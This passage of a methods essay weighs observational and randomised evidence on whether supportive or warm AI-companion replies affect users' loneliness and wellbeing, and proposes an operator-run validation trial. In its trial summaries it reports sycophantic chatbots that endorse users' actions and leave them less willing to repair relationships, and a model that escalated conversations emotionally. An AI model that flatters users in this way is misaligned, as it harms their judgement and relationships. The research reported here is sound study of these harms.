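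The method suits companion logs in one respect, because it can handle a continuous treatment, such as the share of a week's replies that were supportive, for which well-behaved weights are difficult to construct. But the outcome equation has to be right, and the method can't accommodate an effect that depends on a combination of confounders measured at the same time, as when comfort helps only users who are both lonely and sleeping badly. Assuming there are no such effects may be tolerable with a few weekly summaries, but it is hard to defend with dozens of text features.

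### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

The best-known evidence on repeated use comes from surveys rather than logs. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that participants were surveyed four times, each time about the previous four months. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking advice on life decisions as well as companionship.

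Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to report more isolation at the next survey. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection. They call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

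The panel improves on surveys that measure chatbot use and wellbeing only at the same time, because the reported use came before the later loneliness. It also gives good reason to treat loneliness as a time-varying confounder. If lonely people turn to chatbots and chatbot use then makes them lonelier, loneliness at each survey is both a result of earlier use and a cause of later use, like heavy use in the two-week example.

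The order of the surveys doesn't establish that chatbots caused the loneliness. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, an Association for Psychological Science article about this and related research, says chatbot use "led to" isolation, but an observational panel can't justify that wording. As in the earlier two-wave survey of Character.AI users, depression could cause both chatbot use and isolation, and a depressed person might start using a chatbot well before her isolation was at its worst. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as moving house, breaking up with a partner or becoming a parent, but a slow decline in mood or health can begin without any of these.

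Measurement error could produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are isolated at the time of both of two surveys. Chatbots have no effect on anyone, but 40% of the isolated people and 20% of the others use them for company. In each survey, one person in five, chosen at random, answers the question about isolation wrongly. Among people who say they are isolated in the first survey, 73% of chatbot users and 65% of non-users say so again in the second. Chatbot use therefore appears to predict later isolation even among people who gave the same first answer. This happens because some first answers are wrong, and chatbot use gives further evidence of who is truly isolated.

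This kind of error would matter less for a more reliable measure, which might be why the broader scale showed no significant effect of chatbot use. Dunn's explanation is instead that social connection reflects a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

The length of the gap between surveys matters too. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults over six surveys and accounted for stable differences between them. People were lonelier at times when their internet use was more problematic, but neither predicted the other after 6 or 12 months. Problematic internet use differs from talking to a chatbot, but this result suggests that loneliness and screen habits may influence each other over days or weeks. If so,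 a daily log could capture much of the process that surveys months apart would miss.

Even if the four-month associations were causal, they wouldn't show how a year of chatbot companionship compares with a year without it. Estimating that would require the g-formula or weighting, to handle loneliness as a confounder between one period of use and the next, and enough people who had followed each sequence of use. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If about 28% of them used chatbots socially at each survey, around 270 would have done so at all four if they were always the same people, and about six if use at one survey were unrelated to use at the next. The real number is presumably in between, and people who dropped out may have differed in loneliness from those who stayed. The surveys also don't record what the chatbots wrote, so they can't be used to isolate the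 effect of supportive replies.

Randomly assigning whole periods of use avoids the problem of feedback between use and loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, chosen at random. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). The researchers didn't have to adjust for changes in participants' habits during the study, because those changes were part of the effect. But 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the chatbot. This extra human contact may explain the result even if comfort from a chatbot had no effect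 on loneliness.

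## Checking log-based estimates against randomised experiments

A randomised trial removes most of the doubt that matching, weighting and sensitivity analysis leave about hidden differences between users. Researchers have run several large trials of chatbots, but most randomised something other than supportive replies, such as the chatbot's whole personality or access to any chatbot. An analyst therefore has to check what a trial varied before comparing its result with a log-based estimate.

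### Trials of support and agreement

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) isolates support most cleanly of the trials, but it is also the smallest, with thirteen participants. It compared three exercise-coaching chatbots built on GPT-4o that differed only in empathy. One was instructed not to be empathetic, one relied on the model's ordinary empathy, and one looked for cues such as self-criticism and responded to them as a clinician might. Each participant used different versions over the six-week study. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. But their step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the coach's advice improved faster.

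A within-person comparison of 13 people can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and step counts don't measure wellbeing. The study is more useful as an example of how to vary empathy while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

Two larger projects varied agreement, which many coding schemes would count as support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either did or didn't endorse what they had done. After eight turns, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, and the researchers varied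 its tone separately from its content. Endorsing the user's actions did harm, but a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to either outcome. Both experiments measured judgements and intentions straight after one interaction, so they can't show how people felt a week later.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. The chatbot groups discussed personal topics every other day, and all three chatbots had the same instructions about tone. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, but reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70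 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated a sycophantic chatbot 0.54 standard deviations higher than a neutral one for emotional support, although the two differed only in how they treated users' opinions. An analyst who relied on users' ratings to identify supportive replies would therefore be studying agreement as well as comfort. If the analyst then measured wellbeing by the mood of users' next few messages, agreement would probably look beneficial.

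### Trials of whole personalities

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise evidence on wellbeing. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Kirk and colleagues used one to make five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

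People's mood straight after a conversation was about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end of the month, the two groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06).

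Given the trial's results, a month of general warmth is unlikely to produce a large average benefit. But the relationship-seeking versions also joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and disclosed things about themselves. Because these features were bundled together, the effects could cancel out if comfort helped users and simulated emotion harmed them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that accompanied the platform study by Phang and colleagues. The trial randomised 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. There were nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. In the main analysis, both voice groups were slightly less lonely at the end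 than the text group (coefficients −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 4). The comparison between the two voices is the closest to a test of supportive replies, and their results were almost the same.

The main analysis behind these figures controls for how long people chatted each day, but the assigned version affected that time. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Controlling for a post-treatment variable like this can bias the comparison, so the figures aren't straightforward effects of random assignment. For emotional dependence and problematic use, the analysis also adjusts for "initial" scores that were measured after a week of chatting.

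*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave 9,586 new users of the commercial assistant Agnes AI either a warm, empathetic persona or a neutral one for 18 days. Both personas ran on the same model. The warm one increased exchanges by 24.2% and sessions by 8.1%. The paper reports usage and outputs such as files but not wellbeing, so it cannot show whether the extra conversation benefited users. It does show that an operator can randomise a chatbot's manner in ordinary use, at a scale that few academic trials reach.

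### Trials of access

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested a companion designed to be as supportive as possible. The trial randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: chatting with the companion (called Sam), texting another first-year student, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop in their loneliness at about 9%. Students who talked to Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in a journal, but they were no less lonely after two weeks.

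*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam's replies contained more empathy than the human partners' messages. More empathy evidently wasn't enough to reduce loneliness. But the human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in person before texting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. And because no group used an unsupportive chatbot, the trial estimates the effect of having Sam, not of Sam's supportive replies.

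Other trials that gave people access to a companion have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-focused assistant. It also describes a six-week study in which students who had a wellness companion reported better wellbeing than students who didn't.

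By contrast, a two-week break from AI assistants reduced loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. But the break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader measures of wellbeing, and participants mostly lost help with tasks rather than comfort. Dropout is another concern, since 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Payment may explain the difference, since a successful two-week break earned a bonus of $80 and a one-day break earned $5.71. Weighting the data to account for dropout gave similar results, but this corrects only for the causes of dropout that the researchers had recorded.

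The trials suggest that warm or supportive chatbots often improve mood briefly, but evidence of a lasting benefit is weak and mixed. None of the trials estimates how a supportive reply, compared with advice, affects wellbeing a week later.

### Findings that nobody randomised

A randomised trial can also contain observational findings. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after adjustment for their initial loneliness. But the researchers didn't assign how long people chatted beyond the five-minute minimum, so growing loneliness may have led to longer chats. The same may be true of the heavy users in Phang and colleagues' platform data.

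Changes that occur in every group of an experiment also need cautious interpretation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomised whether a chatbot personalised its relationship advice to 992 people over five days. They attribute several changes in how people saw the chatbot to repeated exposure rather than personalisation. But every group both talked to a chatbot and answered the same questions each day, so getting used to the survey could explain some of those changes.

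| Trial | What the researchers randomised | A finding that is observational |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Longer daily use went with more loneliness (0.03) and less socialising (−0.05) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Personality, topic and memory | After a month of chatting, people were more likely to say goodbye to the chatbot than after one chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Feeling almost as understood by the chatbot as by people accounted for 41% of the fall in social satisfaction |
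| Zhao and colleagues | A break of one day or two weeks | Extra socialising in the first week accounted for some of the later fall in loneliness |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Type of personalisation | Views of the chatbot changed over five days in all groups |

The two findings about what "accounted for" an effect are mediation analyses, which need the further assumptions described earlier even in a randomised trial.

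### How two correct estimates can disagree

If a log analysis finds that supportive replies improve wellbeing and a randomised trial finds that they don't, the log analysis may be confounded, but the two may also have estimated different effects.

Log-based estimates and trials may cover different people. In the earlier example, where support helped distressed users by 8 percentage points and harmed calm ones by 1 point, the ATT was 5 points. If only 10% of participants in a trial recruited from the general public were distressed, the average effect would be 0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 points. Both estimates would be correct for the people they cover. This could matter for the null result of Kirk and colleagues, because only a third of their participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

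Experiments and log-based estimates can also compare support with different alternatives. A log-based estimate compares supportive replies with the chatbot's other replies, while Li's experiment compared a supportive companion with a journal. Li's students did no better with the companion than with the journal, but they might have done better with it than with a curt chatbot.

Logs and trials may also compare different degrees of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment and appeal peaked in the moderately relationship-seeking version of their model and were lower in the most extreme one. They estimate that a typical model from 2025 was a little over halfway from the unmodified model to that moderate version. A log from one companion covers only the range of replies that companion tends to write, while a trial can compare extremes that no operator would release. If the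 effect rises and then falls as replies become more relationship-seeking, the two estimates could have opposite signs.

Finally, the effect may change over time. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Discussing a problem initially lowered wellbeing relative to discussing hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. An analyst could therefore find harm or no effect, depending on whether they measured wellbeing that evening or a fortnight later.

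The trials differ from the observational studies of companion users in all these ways. Yuan and colleagues and *Living with AI Companions* followed established users for about a year. A four-week trial of mostly casual users can't refute either study or confirm that companions caused the lower wellbeing. Hidden confounding remains a good explanation for much of it.

### How often adjustment gives the experimental answer

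To find out whether adjustment works, researchers need to compare a trial's estimate with an observational estimate of the same effect in the same people. None of the chatbot trials above includes such a comparison, but researchers have made several very large ones using Facebook data.

In an advertising experiment, Facebook randomly chooses a control group that never sees the advertisement. Everyone else can see it, but whether they do depends on how often they use Facebook and on an automated auction that favours people likely to respond. Researchers can therefore make an experimental estimate of the advertisement's effect using the control group, and an observational estimate by leaving that group out and comparing people who saw the advertisement with similar people who could have seen it but didn't.

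In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) checked observational estimates against randomised experiments for 15 advertising campaigns. The observational methods usually overestimated the effect. In half of the campaigns, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three. The researchers then simulated a hidden variable just strong enough to remove the error. In some campaigns, it had to explain more than all the recorded variables combined. Analysts who benchmark a hidden confounder against recorded variables therefore can't safely assume that it is weaker than all of them combined.

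*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 variables per user. It used propensity-score stratification and double machine learning, a method related to the doubly robust estimator that fits flexible models of both exposure and outcome. The table gives, for each outcome, the median increase that the advertisements appeared to cause.

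| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score stratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method's median estimate was still nearly three times too large for early steps and nearly five times too large for final ones. The relative error was greatest where the true effect was smallest. The researchers blame the data more than the methods, because Facebook doesn't normally keep the details of each auction that determined who saw which ad.

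*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) had a much better result. It used an experiment in which Facebook randomly hid some of the links that people's friends had shared, to measure how much more likely people were to share a link after seeing that a friend had shared it. For the observational estimate, the people from whom Facebook had hidden the link were replaced with people who wouldn't have seen it anyway.

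| Adjustment | How many times as likely people were to share |
|---|---|
| None needed (experiment) | 6.8 |
| None | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | about 22 |
| Age, gender and general use of Facebook | 20.0 |
| Age, gender and earlier sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All of these and earlier sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |

The full adjustment removed 97% of the bias, and the final estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Most of the improvement came from one variable, how often the person had already shared links from the same website. When Eckles and Bakshy left out this variable but kept all the others, including those for the thousands of other websites, the estimate was 11.6. They caution that this kind of variable is less useful for new or rare behaviour, since few people have a relevant history.

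For companions, the closest equivalent is probably an earlier score on the same wellbeing survey. Adjusting for a recent score might remove a lot of bias even with few other variables, whereas adjusting for thousands of engagement measures without a survey score might not. But the score can't reflect a bereavement that happened after the survey, and a companion is likely to offer comfort soon after a bereavement.

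### How far the Facebook results carry over

The advertising estimates failed because Facebook's researchers couldn't reconstruct the auctions. A companion operator that has saved the full inputs can rerun the model to measure the probability of a supportive reply. An outsider with donated transcripts can't do this, and has little reason to expect better results than the advertising researchers got.

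A naive comparison can err in either direction. It overstates the effect of Facebook advertisements because Facebook shows them to people who are already likely to buy. It understates the effect of supportive replies if an AI companion gives them to people who are already distressed.

The success with shared links also depended on the effect being very large. Seeing a friend's link raised the chance of sharing it from 0.019% to 0.130%. Even the unadjusted estimate of this increase, in percentage points, was only 13% too high, because almost nobody shared a link they hadn't seen. The fully adjusted analysis put the sharing rate among people who hadn't seen the link about 9% too low, but this hardly affected the estimate of such a large increase.

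Adjustment worked very well for shared links, but an error of the same proportion would nearly double the apparent benefit of support in the log of 10,000 conversations. In that log, 55% of supported users were well, and 50% of them would have been well without support. If matching underestimated the 50% by 9%, it would give about 45.5%, and the estimated effect would be 9.5 points instead of 5. If the true effect were 1 point, the error would be several times as large as the effect.

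Comparisons outside Facebook are often harder to interpret. Eckles and Bakshy describe studies of job training and cash payments in which the observational and experimental estimates differed partly because the data came from different surveys, places or dates. In some other studies, researchers randomly assigned each participant either to receive a treatment chosen at random or to choose one themselves. This design keeps the population and measurements the same for both estimates, but the two examples Eckles and Bakshy discuss had only 445 and 202 participants. Even the unadjusted observational estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the experimental ones, so the researchers couldn't show that adjustment had removed any bias.

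### A check that an operator could run

An operator could copy the logic of the shared-links study. It would invite adult users to take part, explain that the style of some replies will vary, and survey everyone who agrees. When a participant first describes a personal problem, the chatbot writes its usual reply but doesn't send it yet. If the reply mainly gives advice, the chatbot sends it. If the reply is supportive, a coin toss decides whether the chatbot sends it or discards it and runs again on the same context until it produces a reply that mainly gives advice.

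This creates three groups: users who receive support, held-out users who would have received it but get advice instead, and users who get advice in the ordinary way. Comparing the first two groups gives the ATT, because users are assigned between them at random. Comparing the supported users with matched users from the ordinary advice group gives the estimate an analyst would get from a log. Both comparisons use the same supported users, so any difference between the results comes from differences between the matched users and the held-out users.

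The replacement replies should come from the same model so that "advice" means the same thing in both comparisons. If the model hardly ever gives advice in a context, there is no overlap, and the operator should exclude that context from both comparisons. Everyone, including people who stop using the app, should get the same survey before the index reply and seven days after it. The analyst should finish the matching and record the matched estimate before anyone looks at the held-out group's results.

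A trial like this has to be large. To detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each randomised group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

users. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, that is about 6,400 users per group. It would be unwise to plan for a much larger effect, since the interval that Kirk and colleagues report for a month of relationship-seeking replies rules out a gain in emotional health much above 0.05.

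Those 6,400 users must all answer the second survey, so with a 60% response rate the operator would have to enrol about 10,700 per group. Adjusting for wellbeing in the first survey reduces the number needed, because it removes some of the variation between people. If scores on the two surveys have a correlation of 0.7, about 3,300 answers per group are enough. That is a small fraction of the users on a platform with millions, but far more than most academic trials could recruit.

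The next table shows invented results on a 100-point wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, so 0.05 standard deviations equals 1 point.

| Group | Average wellbeing | Apparent effect of support |
|---|---|---|
| Received support | 56.0 | – |
| Would have received support, got advice | 55.0 | +1.0 |
| Ordinary advice, before matching | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| Ordinary advice, after matching | 55.6 | +0.4 |

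Before matching, the estimate is wrong by 3 points. Matching removes 80% of this error, leaving 0.6 points, but the matched estimate is still less than half the true effect. With 6,400 users in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the matched and held-out users is about 0.7 points, so the remaining error could be due to chance. Reliably detecting an error of 0.6 points would take nearly 18,000 users per group.

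Finding "no significant difference" between the trial and log-based estimates could mean only that the trial was too small. The operator should therefore decide in advance how large an error in the log-based estimate would change its decision, and check whether the confidence interval for the error excludes one that large.

If the matched estimate is close to the experimental one, the operator has some reason to trust the same method on the rest of its log, but only for the same model, outcome and kind of conversation. People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and random assignment among volunteers can't correct for this. To study support over a month, the operator could keep each user on the same policy for four weeks and compare the result with an estimate from the g-formula or weighting.

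### Withholding support and adding it

Withholding comfort from people who have just described a problem would be a decisive objection to the trial if researchers knew that comfort works better than advice, but the trials so far don't establish that. The held-out users also still get a reply that the chatbot might have given them anyway. Making a companion cold is different. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, among people who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Because people chose whether to say goodbye, the comparison isn't fully randomised, but it is a good reason not to use cold replies as the alternative.

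Adding support also carries risks. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions made people sadder about ending their conversations. For every 23 people who used such a version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Trials by Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that supportive replies may also harm users' relationships if the replies include agreement. A trial that increases support should therefore monitor dependence and contact with other people, and its coding scheme should not count as supportive any reply that endorses a user's claims about someone else.

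Operators often change how their chatbots respond without running a trial, and a new model can suddenly alter the replies that millions of people receive. Randomising a few thousand consenting adults exposes fewer people to an untested change and makes harm easier to detect. Consent is still necessary because people who confide in a companion may not expect an experiment, and they don't learn of one by agreeing to general terms of service.

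Consent can affect the result, because a user who knows that a comforting message was chosen at random may find it less comforting. Researchers can describe the range of replies beforehand without saying which one each person will get, and explain the rest afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who left early, which condition they had been in, and let them ask to have their data permanently deleted. In an earlier pilot with 119 people, they noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, and they changed its instructions before the main study.

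Checking replies before participants see them is a further safeguard. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to screen every reply and regenerate any that looked harmful. Without this screening, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. A trial of an AI companion would also need a rule for stopping early if one group's wellbeing fell sharply, and someone outside the product team to apply it.

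The trial should exclude minors, and anyone who shows signs of crisis should leave the randomised part at once and get the operator's normal safety response. These exclusions mean that the trial can't check the log-based estimate for the users whom a wrong estimate could harm most.
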